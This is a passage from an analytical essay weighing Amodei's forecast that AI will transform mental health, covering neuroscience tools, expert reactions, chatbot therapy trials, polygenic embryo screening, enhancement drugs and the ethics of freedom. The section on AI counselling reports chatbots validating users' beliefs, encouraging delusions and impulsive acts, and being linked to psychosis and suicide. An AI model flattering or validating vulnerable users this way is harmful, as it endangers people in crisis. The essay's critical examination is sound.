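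Mineault concludes that translational neuroscience, the work of turning findings into medical benefits, "continues to be hard". This is a problem for Amodei's forecast, because the tools arrived much as he would hope but treatments did not keep pace. It does not refute the forecast, though. Treatments may lag by more than a decade, and Mineault also concludes that forecasters are very bad at predicting exponential technology, so sceptics could be underestimating AI now.

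His review also bears on Amodei's suggestion that better laboratory models, "or even simulations", could reduce the number of rounds of human testing. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort costing about a billion euros, tried to simulate whole brains. Mineault writes that it made modest advances, and that there were no tools to measure many of the details it needed. A simulation of a depressed patient's response to a drug would face the same difficulty. Researchers might avoid this problem with a model that learns from data, as in the mouse vision study, but they would need far more data from patients than they have.

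Optogenetics, Amodei's example of a breakthrough in neuroscience, won the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. In *My Doubts About Optogenetics, Which Just Won a Nobel Prize*, the science writer Horgan (2026) quotes the Nobel Foundation as saying that the method is giving insights into "neurological and psychiatric disorders". Those insights have not yet led to cures, and optogenetics has not produced a treatment for depression. Its clearest benefit to patients has been partly restoring a blind man's sight, in a trial reported in 2021.

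One reason is that precise control of neurons doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion about an illness. Wasinski (2026) warns in *Beyond cell-type specificity* that switching one group of cells on or off can change the rest of the network, so the targeted cells may not be the ones that cause the effect. The results of mood tests in mice also depend on other things, such as how active or well fed the animal is. In one common test, researchers put a rodent in water and treat the moment it stops swimming as a sign of despair. Tanaka writes that such tests have brought patients little benefit, and prefers measures that work in both mice and people, such as brain waves, sleep patterns and willingness to work for a reward.

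Brain stimulation has done more for depression. The FDA cleared magnetic stimulation through the scalp in 2008. In 2022 it cleared a version from Stanford that gives ten short sessions a day for five days and uses a brain scan to choose the target. In the Stanford trial, depression scores four weeks after treatment had fallen by about 52% with real stimulation and 11% with sham stimulation. The trial had only 29 participants, which supports Amodei's point that a small trial is enough to detect a large effect. But four weeks is too short to show that a recovery lasts.

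A trial of deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, shows why the length of a trial matters. Among its 90 patients, 20% of those receiving stimulation had responded after six months, compared with 17% of those whose electrodes were switched off. The sponsor stopped recruiting because success looked unlikely. After two years, by which time everyone was receiving stimulation, about half had responded. The treatment may work slowly, or some patients may have recovered for other reasons, but the researchers could not tell without a comparison group for the full two years.

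Amodei's optimism about "structural" conditions such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities is closer to a hope than a forecast, and no existing tool comes close to what he imagines for them. He argues that reshaping an adult brain is hard but that more intelligence should help greatly. Studies in mice give him some support, since psychedelic drugs can reopen in adults a period of social learning that normally closes in adolescence. But a patient would also need to learn the right things without losing skills and memories they want to keep. Smaller brain regions in psychopaths could be a cause of the condition, a result of it, or a side effect of something else. A trial would also need a meaningful outcome, such as fewer violent offences, which takes years to observe. Amodei notes that the average psychopath probably spends significant time in prison, where it is hard to be sure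 that anyone consents freely to an experiment on their brain.

### The reaction in November 2026

Most experts who publicly responded to Amodei's video for investors said its timetable was impossible. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, who trained as a doctor and epidemiologist before becoming Germany's health minister, was one of the few to include mental illness explicitly.

Gary Marcus collected many of the other replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). He is a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, and he co-edited the essays that Mineault revisited. He called curing mental illness that quickly "absolute fantasy". His arguments are mostly about medicine in general. He says that biologists lack the data and that nobody can shorten clinical trials enough.

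The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, called the goal unattainable. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, which once gave up on xanomeline, considered it unlikely. He wrote that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and that randomised trials in people take the most time. He expects steady, incremental progress. Nicolas Kirchuk, head of a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s, but thought AI might help turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease.

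In early December, *MIT Technology Review* objected that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and that no algorithm can skip this, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). At that pace, a drug would have to enter human trials by late 2029 to meet Amodei's deadline of November 2036, which leaves time for only one attempt. If an excellent drug needs only one year of trials, researchers have until late 2035 to find it and can learn from several failures first. Seven years is an average for ordinary drugs, so it does not refute Amodei's claim about excellent ones. But he has no example of a psychiatric drug that took one year, and xanomeline-trospium took about six years from its mid-stage trial to approval.

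Another widely repeated criticism was probably aimed at someone other than Amodei. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said "complete BS" about a claim that AI could cure 90% of diseases in seven years, according to Ramesh's *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026). Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* presented the remark as a response to forecasts like Amodei's. Leiden's evidence is still relevant. Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own.

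Very few of these replies explain how mental illness is different. Alheli Picazo, whom Marcus quotes, said "that's not how mental illness works" but did not elaborate. Psychiatrists were largely absent from the coverage, and most of the critics came from cancer research, cardiology and the drug industry. Hardly anyone raised the problem of defining a cure, which is arguably the strongest objection to this part of the forecast.

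Support came mainly from other technology leaders. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, has suggested that AI could cut drug discovery from years to months or even weeks. He was speaking about drugs in general, not psychiatric drugs in particular. Ramesh notes that Hassabis also acknowledges how much work remains after predicting a protein's structure, including checking that a drug works and is safe.

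The closest thing to an answer from Anthropic came before the criticism. In an update on 27 October, the company said it was working with six organisations that develop medicines and had started its own drug programmes, some of them for rare childhood diseases such as forms of muscular dystrophy. It acknowledged that most of this work had not reached human testing. In their letter to investors, the founders add that Anthropic's AI can cut the time it takes to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. This saves significant time, but only after the patients have been treated and followed up.

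## AI counselling, embryo screening and enhancement

People already use early versions of the AI counselling, genetic embryo screening and drugs to sharpen a healthy mind that Amodei forecasts. The results so far give some idea of the improvements powerful AI would have to make to fulfil his forecast.

### AI counselling

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot in the best-known trial of an AI therapist. They trained it on simulated therapy conversations written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The conversations followed cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

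*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot at once, with daily reminders for four weeks, and made the other 104 wait eight weeks. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

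After four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point scale had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average reduction of 51% in depression, but that figure includes any improvement that people would have had anyway. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is a better measure, though it may still overstate the chatbot's effect. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing and may put off seeking other help, while Therabot users had attention and a reason to expect improvement. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials compare the chatbot with another activity and with a human therapist.

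Pooled results are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a November 2026 meta-analysis, found an average effect size of 0.40 for depression across ten trials with 1,301 participants, and almost exactly zero for anxiety across eight trials with 1,161 participants. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, an earlier review of 14 studies, also reports short-term gains for depression and mixed results for anxiety. That review includes older programs such as Woebot, which relied on scripted replies, so newer chatbots might do better.

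It is also unclear how much more a specialised chatbot helps than a general one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. The trial makes the right comparison, but with about 60 people per group it can reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.5 or more, and the difference between two chatbots is probably smaller.

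Staff in the Therabot trial also monitored the chatbot. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At the same rate, a service with a million similar users would need about 140,000 safety interventions in a couple of months. Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general one with no clinician overseeing it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even a low rate of bad replies would affect many people in danger, whether or not the chatbot caused their suicidal thoughts.

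Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the DSM-IV task force, is one of the strongest critics of AI therapy, yet he welcomes much of it. In *Warning*, Frances (2025) says the chatbot sessions he reviewed were all good and some were brilliant. He likes that chatbots remember past sessions, cost little, are available at any hour and make it easier for people to reveal secrets. He can imagine almost everyone consulting an AI coach or therapist many times a day, which is very close to what Amodei hopes for.

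Frances's main objection is that chatbots tend to validate whatever a user thinks. This may comfort someone with everyday worries, but it can make things much worse for a person with psychosis, mania or an eating disorder. He cites stress tests in which chatbots encouraged strange beliefs and impulsive acts, and a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a teenager's suicide. He acknowledges that he relies mostly on intuition and experience, because there have been few controlled trials.

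In December 2026, Allen Frances told Webb (2026), in *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*, that there are now many reported cases of chatbots triggering or accelerating psychosis, suicidal impulses and eating disorders. Case reports can't show how common this is, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Frances wants therapists to use chatbots as assistants in treatment, with instructions written for each patient. He thinks people with severe mental illness, addictive tendencies, dementia or chronic social isolation should not use chatbot therapists until the chatbots are much safer.

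If Frances is right, AI counselling is currently much better suited to the everyday problems in Amodei's forecast than to schizophrenia or addiction. Privacy is another problem for Amodei's "AI coach". Frances warns that companies may store or sell what users tell a chatbot, and that courts can demand it.

The strongest argument for AI counselling is the shortage of therapists. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, says there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. With so many patients, a chatbot with a modest effect could do a lot of good, but it would mostly spread an existing treatment. When Cuijpers and colleagues pooled trials of human psychotherapy for depression in 2021, they found that about 41% of patients responded, usually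 meaning their symptoms halved, compared with 17% in usual care. So a chatbot as good as a human therapist would still leave more than half of its patients without that much improvement. A cure would require AI to help invent better therapies, which Amodei also expects but none of these trials tested.

### Embryo screening

Amodei thinks embryo screening will probably make it possible to prevent most mental illness. Companies already sell a version of this screening to couples having in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and the company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The score estimates inherited risk by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the lowest score.

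The benefit of embryo selection can sound very different depending on whether a company reports the relative or the absolute reduction in risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives the example of type 2 diabetes, where choosing the best of five embryos would cut the lifetime risk from 30% to 20%. That is a relative reduction of one third and an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points. Schizophrenia affects only about 1% of people, so even a large relative reduction is small in absolute terms.

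Lencz and colleagues published a model of this in 2021. They assumed that everyone has some underlying liability to an illness, made up of genetic and other influences, and that people whose liability passes a threshold become ill. When parents choose the embryo with the lowest score, the child's risk is approximately:

risk ≈ P(Z > (t + i × √(r² / 2)) / σ)

Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and t is the threshold, which is 2.33 for an illness that affects 1% of people. r² is the share of variation in liability that the score explains, about 7% for schizophrenia in people of European ancestry. The model halves r² because embryos from the same parents vary only about half as much as unrelated people. The lowest of five scores is on average i = 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and σ, the spread of liability after selection, is about 0.99.

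With these numbers, selection has the same effect as raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.57, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.51%. The other cases below use the same model, and the last also assumes that genes account for 80% of the variation in liability.

| Case | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two embryos, current score | 1% | 0.72% | 28% | 0.28 points |
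| Five embryos, current score | 1% | 0.51% | 49% | 0.49 points |
| Five embryos, score explaining 24% of variation | 1% | 0.23% | 77% | 0.77 points |
| Five embryos, current score, one parent with schizophrenia | 8.7% | 5.3% | 39% | 3.4 points |

About 200 couples would each have to screen five embryos with the current score to prevent one case of schizophrenia, or about 30 couples if one parent has the disorder. These figures assume that couples choose the embryo with the lowest score. Lencz and colleagues found that parents who only avoid embryos with very high scores gain little.

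The third row best supports Amodei's prediction. Common gene variants account for roughly 24% of the variation in liability to schizophrenia, so screening embryos with a score that captured all of them could prevent about three-quarters of cases among children screened as embryos. AI could plausibly help researchers get closer to such a score, though they would also need DNA from many more people.

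In practice, the benefit is likely to be smaller. The model assumes five embryos that could each become a baby, and many IVF patients have fewer. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that prediction is harder in embryos than in adults. One reason is that some of a score's apparent accuracy comes from differences between families, such as income, which don't help parents choose between siblings.

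Timing is a more serious problem for the forecast. Schizophrenia usually begins between the late teens and early thirties, so a child screened as an embryo in 2027 might not become ill until the late 2040s. Researchers can test a score on adult siblings, but no one could show within ten years that screening had prevented the illness. Screening also would not help anyone already alive, which includes almost everyone who will have schizophrenia in 2036. Only about 2.6% of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents chose the best of five embryos, the number of schizophrenia cases in that generation would fall by little more than 1%.

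Amodei is partly right that recent studies ease the worry that screening against a disorder would also select against good traits. In 2018, the Brainstorm Consortium compared 25 brain disorders and found that genetic risk for depression tends to go with less education, while risk for bipolar disorder and anorexia tends to go with more. Selecting against bipolar disorder might therefore slightly reduce education, which selecting against depression would not do. But education is easy to measure, and nobody has comparable data on traits such as kindness or originality.

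Turkheimer argues in *The New Eugenics Companies* that this leaves the companies with a dilemma. If scores for behaviour barely work, parents gain nothing from them, and if they do work, the companies are running unregulated experiments on babies. His example is depression, where he says nobody knows what would happen if many parents selected against it. Schizophrenia is a partial exception, because even a weak score can help a family at high risk. But Turkheimer is right that side effects would grow as the scores improve, so the better version Amodei hopes for would also need more careful study.

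Professional bodies mostly oppose selling the service now. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics wrote that "the practice has moved too fast with too little evidence" (quoted in an article saved on Readwise). The European Society of Human Genetics called it "an unproven, unethical practice". In 2022 Lencz and other psychiatric geneticists warned in *Lancet Psychiatry* against using it for psychiatric and cognitive traits. According to a 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, the UK, Germany and France have banned it, while the United States has no rules. According to the same piece, it is hard to justify denying the service to parents who have schizophrenia themselves. That view fits the numbers above.

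The companies argue that parents should be able to use whatever information might spare a child serious illness. *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* (Dwoskin and Torbati, 2026) reports that Noor Siddiqui, who founded one of the companies, told potential customers that genome analysis would help eradicate disease. Kian Sadeghi, who founded another, Nucleus, traces his interest to a family tragedy (Longreads, 2026).

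Amodei expects AI to improve genetics, but some investors in embryo editing, which changes genes instead of choosing between embryos, are motivated partly by fear of AI. Longreads notes that they hope to engineer children brilliant enough to outsmart superintelligent machines. Benson-Tilsen, who is racing to counter that threat, told Mother Jones (2026) that after seven years on the problem he doesn't think anyone today is smart enough to solve it.

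### Drugs for healthy people

Amodei bases his prediction about everyday problems on drugs such as modafinil, which treats narcolepsy, and Ritalin (methylphenidate), which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. He expects AI to find many more such drugs, and perhaps new methods that use light or magnetic fields.

Existing drugs improve thinking only slightly in healthy, rested people. Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in 2020 and found an average effect size of 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate across a range of mental tasks. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate had a larger effect on recall and sustained attention, at just over 0.4. Modafinil is more useful to people who are short of sleep, but it only postpones their need for sleep.

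These drugs can also make people try harder without doing better. In 2023, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or a placebo in separate sessions. The participants had to choose the most valuable combination of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. They tried harder on the drugs but chose less valuable combinations. Many who did better than average on the placebo did worse than average on methylphenidate.

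Most of these trials tested one or a few doses in a laboratory, so they can't show whether months of use would improve someone's work, let alone make life more fulfilling. Insomnia, anxiety and, with methylphenidate, dependence matter more with regular use. A healthy person also has less to gain than a patient, so an enhancement drug would have to be safer than a treatment for schizophrenia to be worth taking.

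Research on psychedelic drugs gives some support to Amodei's most ambitious prediction, that ordinary experience could become much better. In 2006 Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins gave psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, to 36 volunteers. Two months later, 67% rated the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. But about a third felt strong or extreme fear during the session, and the volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities. The result supports Amodei's claim that people are capable of a much wider range of experience than they usually have. It is weaker evidence that anyone could feel this way often, or that such experiences would stay as meaningful if they were frequent.

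### Freedom, pressure and what counts as better

In the essay's section on physical health, Amodei defines biological freedom as the idea that everyone "should be empowered to choose what they want to become". It would include choices about weight, appearance and reproduction. He suggests that better everyday experience is "perhaps the neuroscience version" of biological freedom or of a longer life.

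The argument from autonomy is fairly strong for adults. People already change their mental states with coffee, therapy and meditation, and few object. Depression or constant anxiety can stop people from acting on their plans, so a treatment that removes it gives them more control over their lives. If the treatment is safe and they can refuse it, there is little reason to stop adults from using it.

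The argument from freedom is much weaker for embryo screening, because the parents choose and the child lives with the result. Amodei includes reproduction in biological freedom without separating choices people make for themselves from those they make for their children. One can still defend screening against severe illness by appealing to the child's welfare rather than to freedom, since almost any child would want to avoid schizophrenia. That defence is harder to make for a trait such as shyness, which many people would not want to lose.

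Choices can also stop being free without anyone changing the law. If most of a company's employees take a drug that lets them work longer, the others may feel they have to take it too. Governments could go further. Law & Liberty's *A Modest Proposal to Create a New Humanity* recounts the law professor Henry Greely's worry that easy embryo testing might become mandatory. Amodei rejects coercion, but he treats refusal as a problem because he fears that the people least able to make good decisions will turn down technologies that would help them decide better, and could end up as a "dystopian underclass". He wants to address this by improving people's understanding of science. That is better than force, but people who understand a drug may still not want it.

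Amodei accepts that people will worry about enhancement being "only for the rich". He replies that markets lower prices over time, as they did with mobile phones, and that voters in rich democracies will demand access. This is plausible for pills, since modafinil is already a cheap generic. IVF is a less encouraging precedent, because it has existed since 1978 and a single cycle in the United States still usually costs well over $10,000, not including any polygenic test.

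Even with equal access, people would disagree about what to improve. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Reengineered*, Frischmann and Selinger imagine people dividing points among human traits, and note that some would put more into autonomy and others into sociability. Amodei would presumably let each person decide. But an enhancement that alters someone's mood or motivation also alters how they judge the result, so their later satisfaction is weak evidence that they chose well. The companies that develop the drugs and train the AI coaches would also decide which options people have.

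Benjamin Riley made the harshest version of this criticism in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (2024), published within days of the essay. He objects that Amodei takes a capitalist view of intellectual life by treating intelligence as a factor of production, and mocks him for listing human habits and laws among the constraints on progress. Émile Torres, in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Tech Policy Press), instead uses "digital eugenics" to mean replacing humans with AI, which Amodei does not propose.

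Eugenics usually means trying to improve a population by influencing who is born, and governments have often done it by force. The essay gives little support for the charge of eugenics in this sense. Amodei opposes coercion, wants poor countries to share the benefits, and devotes most of the section to helping people who are already alive. He discusses embryo screening only as a way to prevent disease, although he also thinks it is probably possible to improve mental abilities "across the board". In the essay, he does not combine embryo selection with a campaign for more births or claim that intelligence is mainly genetic, which are the faults that the historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, finds in some technology leaders.

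Riley's charge is more convincing against the essay's assumptions about which minds need fixing. Amodei lists "low-functioning autism" and intellectual disabilities alongside depression and addiction as causes of a very low quality of life. Some people with these conditions, and their families, would say that much of the difficulty comes from poor support and other people's attitudes. He doesn't discuss that view, and if parents used his list to screen embryos, fewer people would be left to argue for it.
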